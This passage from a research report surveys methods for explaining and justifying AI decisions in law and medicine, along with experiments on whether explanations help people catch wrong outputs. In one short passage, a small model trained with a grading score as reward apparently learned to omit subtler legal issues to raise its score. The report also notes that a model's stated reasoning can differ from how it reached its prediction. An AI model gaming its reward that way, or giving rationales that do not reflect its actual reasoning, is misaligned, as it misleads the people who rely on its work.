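The rule does not settle Owen's case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges in this position turn to considerations such as justice and policy, and how their reasons then guide later courts. If the appeal tribunal rules against Owen, an employee with short service but otherwise the same factors will have to lose too.

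### A debate about the output

Prakken and Ratsma use this kind of reasoning alongside a black box. Their program needs the training cases, the black box's output for the new case and a list of which side each factor favours, but it does not need access to the model's internals. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) cites earlier researchers who argued that methods based on cases and arguments best capture how open to dispute legal decisions are.

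Suppose the black box outputs "win" for Owen, whose employer had kept on several colleagues who had also stolen. The program sets out a debate between a proponent, who defends the output, and an opponent.

1. The proponent cites a past case that had the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. Here it is Grace's.
2. The opponent objects that Owen stole and Grace did not, or cites a similar case that the employer won.
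3. The proponent answers each objection. For example, the employer's leniency towards the colleagues might cancel out the theft.

Another possible answer is that one factor can replace another. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, a company won a trade secret case against someone who had deceived it. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead, and the proponent can reply that deception and bribery are both questionable ways to get a secret.

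The debate is complete when the proponent has an answer to everything the opponent could raise. It then shows, in Prakken and Ratsma's words, "under which assumptions the decision can be justified", but not how the black box arrived at "win". In Owen's case, the assumption is that leniency towards colleagues makes up for the theft, which his employer can dispute.

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win, as long as there is some past case to cite. This is because their rules allow an empty answer, which asserts that a difference doesn't matter without giving a reason. If the black box outputs "lose" for Nadia, the proponent can cite an employee who lost and dismiss every difference this way. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but the user does learn from it that accepting the output would make the precedents contradict each other. She learns nothing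 from the win alone, so she needs to see the proponent's assumptions.

They tried the method on public data about mushrooms, telephone customers and applicants to a master's programme. Almost 99 per cent of the mushrooms, 80 per cent of the applicants and only 48 per cent of the customers were consistent with the rest of the data. For the other customers, the outcome conflicted with that of someone whose features pointed at least as strongly the same way. This is unsurprising, since customers don't follow precedent when they cancel their contracts. But courts also contradict each other. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) extends a related method to conflicting precedents, whereas earlier methods of this kind assumed that precedents would not conflict.

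There were also many equally good precedents to start from, on average 77 for a customer and 106 for an applicant. When Prakken and Ratsma left out the cases in which the precedent had no relevant differences, the averages fell to 19 and 6. An organisation would still have some freedom to choose the precedent that makes the best impression.

The method also assumes that a factor always favours the same side, whatever the other factors are. Ruth's model broke this assumption, because a missing hearing helped only employees with long service. Prakken and Ratsma accept that their method may suit non-linear models less well, and most black boxes are non-linear.

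### Reasonable Machines

*Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020), a research manifesto with no experiments, proposes surrounding a black box with an "ethico-legal governor", a separate program that reasons by explicit logic. Regulators would write its legal and moral rules. When the black box proposes an action, the governor would search the rules for reasons that justify it, check that the action complies with the rules, and control whether it goes ahead.

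The governor's search doesn't depend on how the black box works. Benzmüller and Lomfeld defend this by comparing the system to people, who, according to many psychological accounts, act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. A legal system can ignore the original impulse if the action and the stated reasons meet its standards. They conclude that "transparency is not needed as long as the system generates post-hoc reasons".

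Peters objected that explanation programs have no influence on the black box. The governor would have some influence, because it could stop an action. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also suggest training the black box on the reasons, so that its outputs gradually come to fit them. They are less convincing when they suggest that a second neural network could produce the reasons instead. They accept that nobody could follow how this network works either, but think this matters less if its reasons consistently meet the required standards. Someone would then have to check those reasons independently.

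Logicians have built some of the parts of a system that could give such reasons. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a procedure for a logic of choices and duties, which can express statements such as "the employer ought to see to it that there is a hearing". Given a set of duties and facts, the procedure can check whether a planned choice complies. It returns either a proof or a counter-model, which is a possible situation where all the premises are true but the supposed conclusion is false. Lyon and van Berkel acknowledge that such methods may be too slow for decisions that have to be made quickly.

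They also note that in computer science "justification" often means an account of the reasoning behind each step, which a proof provides. But a flawless proof that a dismissal complies with a set of rules does not ethically justify the dismissal if the rules are bad.

### Herbert's responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want systems to give reasons so that somebody can be responsible for a decision. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last, possibly because of her race. If the system rejects her automatically, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

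Baum and colleagues argue that a person, such as the personnel manager Herbert, should often make the decision after seeing the system's recommendation. He then has an incentive to be careful. But he can be responsible only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, so he needs an explanation of the recommendation. They favour an explanation that gives reasons, especially for cases where he and the system disagree.

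The system may also use information that Herbert doesn't have, and Herbert may know something that isn't in the system's data. Suppose the system recommends an applicant for the Leeds office because she speaks Portuguese, and Herbert knows that the office has just lost its only Brazilian client. He can use what he knows to discount that reason only if the system shows it to him along with the recommendation.

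Closing a responsibility gap seems to require the system's actual reasons, which a separate justifier doesn't supply. Suppose the system ranked April lower because of her race, but the justifier cites her limited management experience. Herbert checks her CV, sees that this is true and rejects her. Baum and colleagues point out that someone can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he had no way to know that her race had affected her rank. The justifier would then leave a responsibility gap for the discrimination.

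### Defending a racist model

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how far an organisation acting in bad faith could go in justifying its decisions. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida whom officials had assessed with COMPAS. They kept 4,937 for reference and simulated decisions about the other 1,235, labelling each defendant as low or high risk.

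Their program had to justify each label with a simple statement that anyone could check. The statement could name at most two features, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age. In the reference records, people with those features had to have reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole group. The program tried every combination and kept all that passed, including some that may have passed by chance.

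Zhou and Joachims used it to defend four systems: one that gave the original COMPAS labels, one that sorted defendants by race, one that had perfect foresight, and one that was random.

| System | Decisions with a usable justification | Decisions with justifications only for the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 91.5% | 105 |
| Sorted by race | 88.2% | 146 |
| Perfect foresight | 91.7% | 103 |
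| Random | 83.2% | 207 |

The program could justify either label for 846 of the 1,235 defendants, or about 68 per cent. For example, a man might have several adult convictions but none as a juvenile. People with several adult convictions may reoffend more than average, and people with no juvenile record may reoffend less. The program then outputs whichever of these facts fits the label.

Unlike a legal argument, each statement gives a single consideration and leaves out everything on the other side, so most of these "justifications" don't justify the decision. But a defendant who gets one can't easily tell, because the statement is correct.

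### Objections, blocks and audits

One safeguard is to require the best argument against the decision along with the reason for it. In each of the 846 cases, a justification for the opposite label passed the same test, so a defendant given both would have seen that the stated reason didn't settle the matter. Prakken and Ratsma's debates offer this safeguard because the opponent can raise every available objection.

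A system that shows both sides can still weigh them differently for Black and white defendants. If a white defendant got a low-risk label, a Black defendant with the same record can cite that decision as precedent, and only an empty answer could then defend a high-risk label. A ban on empty answers would therefore catch some of this discrimination.

It would catch less as the number of factors grows. Suppose each factor is equally likely to help or hurt a defendant, independently of the others. The new case then has a 1/4 chance of being weaker than the old one on any given factor. With 10 factors, the chance that it is at least as strong on all of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. With 20, it is about 0.3 per cent. A longer list describes people more accurately but makes it easier to find a difference between any two of them.

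Another safeguard, based on the governor in *Reasonable Machines*, is to block any decision that has no justification. Under Zhou and Joachims's test, this would have blocked 146 of the racist system's decisions (12 per cent) and 105 of the original system's (9 per cent). The other 88 per cent of the racist system's decisions would still have passed, so blocking achieves little with a test this lenient.

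A governor works better if the law allows only a few grounds for a decision. Suppose an agency may refuse a benefit only if the claim was late or the claimant's income is too high. A governor could then stop every refusal of a claimant who applied on time and whose income was low enough. But if the agency may excuse lateness, a black box could excuse it for white claimants and refuse Black claimants who were late, and every refusal would still have a valid legal ground. Somebody would have to compare many cases to discover the discrimination.

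Zhou and Joachims calculated how often the cases that a justification could apply to had received the same label. With up to three features per justification, the average was 67 per cent for the original system and 62 per cent for the racist one. An auditor would have no obvious threshold for telling the two systems apart, because any justification simple enough to read will have exceptions.

When they then let the justifications mention race, the figure for the racist system rose to 92 per cent, while the original system's rose only to 69 per cent. An auditor could run this test using only the cases and the decisions, without any explanation from the organisation. Zhou and Joachims therefore think outside audits may be a better check on a whole system than a right to explanation. Audits are less useful to a defendant who wants to know whether his own label is right, as Tom's place in the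 kidney queue showed.

### Deriving the decision from its reasons

A justifier can rationalise because the decision has already been made. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that avoids this by deriving the decision from the reasons. It matches patients to clinical trials, which have written rules about who can take part. It uses a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical conditions, instead of asking a language model for a verdict in one step.

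VERDICT returns the decision with a trace of how the solver derived it. It also lists the assumptions the decision depends on and the pivotal conditions, which would reverse the decision if they changed. Suppose a trial excludes people with kidney disease, and a patient's file has no recent kidney test. The system might output "eligible" on the assumption that her kidneys are healthy. Her doctor could override the assumption and run the solver again.

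The trace explains the decision and, relative to the trial's rules, justifies it. This works only where somebody can write the rules in advance. A person or program also has to translate the patient's file into logical conditions, and a mistake there will produce a valid derivation from a false premise.

### Grading a legal argument

Language models can write legal arguments without a fixed list of factors, but checking whether the arguments are good is harder. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built a test from 24,406 South Korean judgments in civil and administrative law. They used a language model to turn each judgment into a tree of issues, with the court's conclusion on each issue. In one case, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The insurer must pay if the death was an accident, meaning it was sudden,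 fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or died of an existing illness.

A model receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and writes out its reasoning. It earns 5 points for the correct order, up to 2 for covering the issues the court considered, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. If a model gets the order right, covers six of the ten issues in a case and agrees with the court on four, it scores 5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 7.4 out of 10.

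Lee and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 cases. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 5.71. In the insurance case, a paramedic's report led OpenAI's o3 to conclude wrongly that the person had choked. A small Korean model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never mentioned the three conditions for an accident. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Two groups of lawyers graded 44 of the answers and agreed closely, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best language models agreed with the lawyers less closely, with scores of 0.62 to 0.74. The model used for most of the grading was also more lenient than the lawyers, because it accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to the right ones.

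Lee and colleagues also tried to improve a small model. Giving it relevant statutes and cases raised its total score by about 0.4 points and improved all three parts of the score. Training it with the score as a reward made its conclusions more accurate, but it then covered fewer issues. They think it learned to leave out the subtler issues, where it was more likely to be wrong. Such omissions weaken a justification, because the losing party's best argument may be on one of those issues.

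The test measures agreement with the court's reasons, so a model gets no credit for a better argument than the court's. The facts also came from the whole judgment and may reflect knowledge of the outcome, as the British tribunal summaries did. A high score would not show that the written argument produced the predicted order, since a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its prediction.

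### Who supplies the factors?

All these methods depend on somebody's choice of vocabulary. If the list of factors leaves out pregnancy, no argument from precedent can include the objection that an employer dismissed a woman for being pregnant. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want regulators to define the rules through a legitimate political process. This gives the public some say, but regulators are slow and will not foresee every case.

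In their experiments, Prakken and Ratsma used a quicker method. They treated a feature as favouring an outcome if the two were correlated in the data. In the pneumonia records, this would have made asthma a factor in favour of survival. The program could then have produced the argument that an asthmatic patient should go home because a similar patient without asthma had survived, and the precedent rule would have supported it. Correlation alone doesn't show whether a feature is a genuine factor or a shortcut, so someone who knows the subject has to check the list of factors.

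A factor can also come from another black box. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* reports that the Dutch tax authorities used one to create risk profiles of people who might be committing childcare benefits fraud. If an official enters "high risk" as a factor, a program can use it to build a well-formed argument for stopping someone's payments, even though nobody can say what the risk score is based on.

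Even with a good list of factors, somebody has to decide which ones are present. Owen may deny that he stole anything. Once "theft" is in his file, the program will produce arguments only about how much the theft matters, not about whether it happened, even though most real disputes are at least partly about what happened.

A lawyer-like argument from a system can also obscure who is responsible for it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that explainable systems may let their designers escape responsibility. A program can't lose its job or pay damages, but the organisation that uses it can be held to account, and it should have to name the people who chose the factors and the person who entered them. Otherwise Owen may receive a clear argument against him and still not know who to ask for the evidence that he stole.

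## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

A tribunal that reads a program's argument against Owen still has to decide whether to accept it. European law sometimes gives people the right to have a human reconsider an automated decision, but this protects them only if the human notices when the output is wrong. Explanations are supposed to help the human notice. They help if people who see them accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more often than people who see only the output.

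Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept. If a program makes 20 mistakes and its user accepts 16 of them, her over-reliance is 80 per cent.

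Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate while also leading them to accept more wrong outputs. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an adviser accepts 60 of the 80 correct outputs and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 70 questions right. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the correct outputs but rejects only 7 of the wrong ones, so she gets 79 right. Her accuracy rises by nine percentage points only because she accepts more outputs, both correct and wrong. If the program were right just half the time, the same acceptance rates would lead her to answer 62.5 per cent of questions correctly with or without explanations.

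Over-reliance is also different from trust and satisfaction, which are attitudes that researchers measure with questionnaires. Someone can find an explanation clear and helpful and still accept every mistake the system makes.

### Heatmaps of the wrong thing

In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a trial by Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and test results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians assessed two of the patients without help, and 73 per cent of those judgements were right. They saw a model's predictions for six other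 patients and advice from an imaginary colleague for the remaining one.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the predictions with a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The other 231 saw only the predictions. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73 per cent baseline, in percentage points.

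| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased models, which was not a significant improvement. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice that the models were relying on the wrong features. She says that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means before it can help. Even then, a prediction made for a bad reason can be correct. An 85-year-old whose heatmap highlights her bones may still have pneumonia, so a clinician who spots the problem has to go back to her own judgement. That would have been better here, since the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time by themselves and about 64 per cent of the time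 with a biased model and its heatmap.

The trial was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Clinicians treating real patients might check more carefully, or they might have less time to check.

### Seeing the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model, in which users can see everything the model does, avoids these problems. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

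The simplest formula for pricing flats added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people who saw an eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though people would have done better on ordinary flats by copying the model's prices than by adjusting them.

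The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The published test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second, which repeated the first with 750 new people and lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing the formula also made no detectable difference in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

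The formula did help the researchers, who saw from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom flat accordingly. A readable model may therefore be more useful to an auditor with time to look for its weak points than to a user deciding a single case.

### Paths through walls

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that explanations often fail because checking them is as much work as doing the task alone. They predicted that people would catch more mistakes if checking were much easier than doing the task, and tested this in five studies with 731 people.

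Participants had to find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it clearly reduced over-reliance, with an estimated difference of 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If these figures are in log-odds, as seems likely from their size, people without the path had nearly six times the odds of accepting a wrong exit.

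The format of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn path, but they were tedious to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

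These conditions are unusually favourable, because everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall, and the researchers made sure that the path for every wrong exit crossed one. An unbroken path also proves that the exit is right, so it justifies the answer as well as explaining it. A heatmap doesn't prove that an answer is right. Neither does a legal argument that relies on Owen's theft, because checking the theft may take as long as deciding the case without the program.

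### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people and the system performed separately and together. The paper reports the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

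On average, people working with a system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07).

The results depended heavily on whether people or the system were better at the task. When people alone beat the system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the system 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the system 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust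 the system.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and the system performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations, but this conclusion may be too broad. Results varied widely between experiments, and an average over all kinds of explanation could hide a benefit from the few that are easy to check. The analysis also measured overall performance, not how often people accepted wrong outputs.

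### Language models that explain themselves

Most of the systems in those experiments gave a prediction, sometimes with a highlighted image or a few feature scores. Language models usually give reasons without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied how such reasons affect people answering difficult factual questions. The paper uses "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer, whether or not they helped produce it, which this report calls an attempted justification.

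In the experiment, 308 participants saw answers attributed to an imaginary language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. Each answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources, which let users check an answer against something other than the model's own words, increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

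People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with seeing no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Readers also have no such clue when a fluent explanation is false but consistent.

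*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a result much like the invented adviser's. Explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance, a measure that combines accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, so the overall gain came from cases where the advice was right. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of correct overriding runs from 0.69 to 1.20, or an overriding rate of roughly 32 to 44 per cent with explanations, so explanations could still modestly raise or lower that rate.

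Recent evidence from medicine is also weak. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction. Adding an image that highlighted what had influenced the model raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. Another of the eight studies tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual images did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

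### What judges do with a risk score

Judges have more practice at making decisions than most participants in these experiments, and they have to defend their rulings in public. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews what happens when criminal courts give judges a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

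The best study is the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommends how to treat defendants before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their decisions did not have significantly different false positive or false negative rates for reoffending from decisions made without the tool.

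Other studies also found that judges often override such recommendations, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude there is no sign of over-reliance, but frequent overriding doesn't show that judges override the right recommendations. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to know which recommendations were wrong, and they can't know this for detained defendants.

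Some overrides are mistakes. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a poor predictor of how they would behave. In Virginia, being Black was associated with a longer sentence when judges departed from the tool's advice.

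None of this shows whether explanations help judges. The trial compared giving judges a recommendation with giving them none, and the review describes no experiment in which judges received the same recommendation with and without an explanation. The Public Safety Assessment is also a points system with nine factors and whole-number weights that anyone can add up, so evidence about it can't show how judges would respond to a black box. There is even less evidence for civil courts and employment tribunals.

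### Better answers or better reasons?

Most of these studies count correct answers, so they can't show whether explanations lead people to decide for better reasons. A clinician who correctly diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is 85 gets the same credit as one who recognises it on the X-ray.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each answer was justified. They gave higher ratings when the answer came with an explanation, sources or both. But explanations also made participants more likely to rely on wrong answers, so a high rating shows only that a justification looked good to someone who did not know the correct answer.

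In law, even the correct answer is hard to establish. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi studied risk assessment partly because it is much easier to check whether a defendant missed a court date than whether an opinion is legally correct. To measure how good judges' reasons are, researchers could ask lawyers to grade rulings that judges wrote with and without a program's explanation, without telling the lawyers which were which. This seems feasible, because the lawyers who graded language models' arguments about Korean cases agreed closely with each other. The review describes no study of judges that has tried it.
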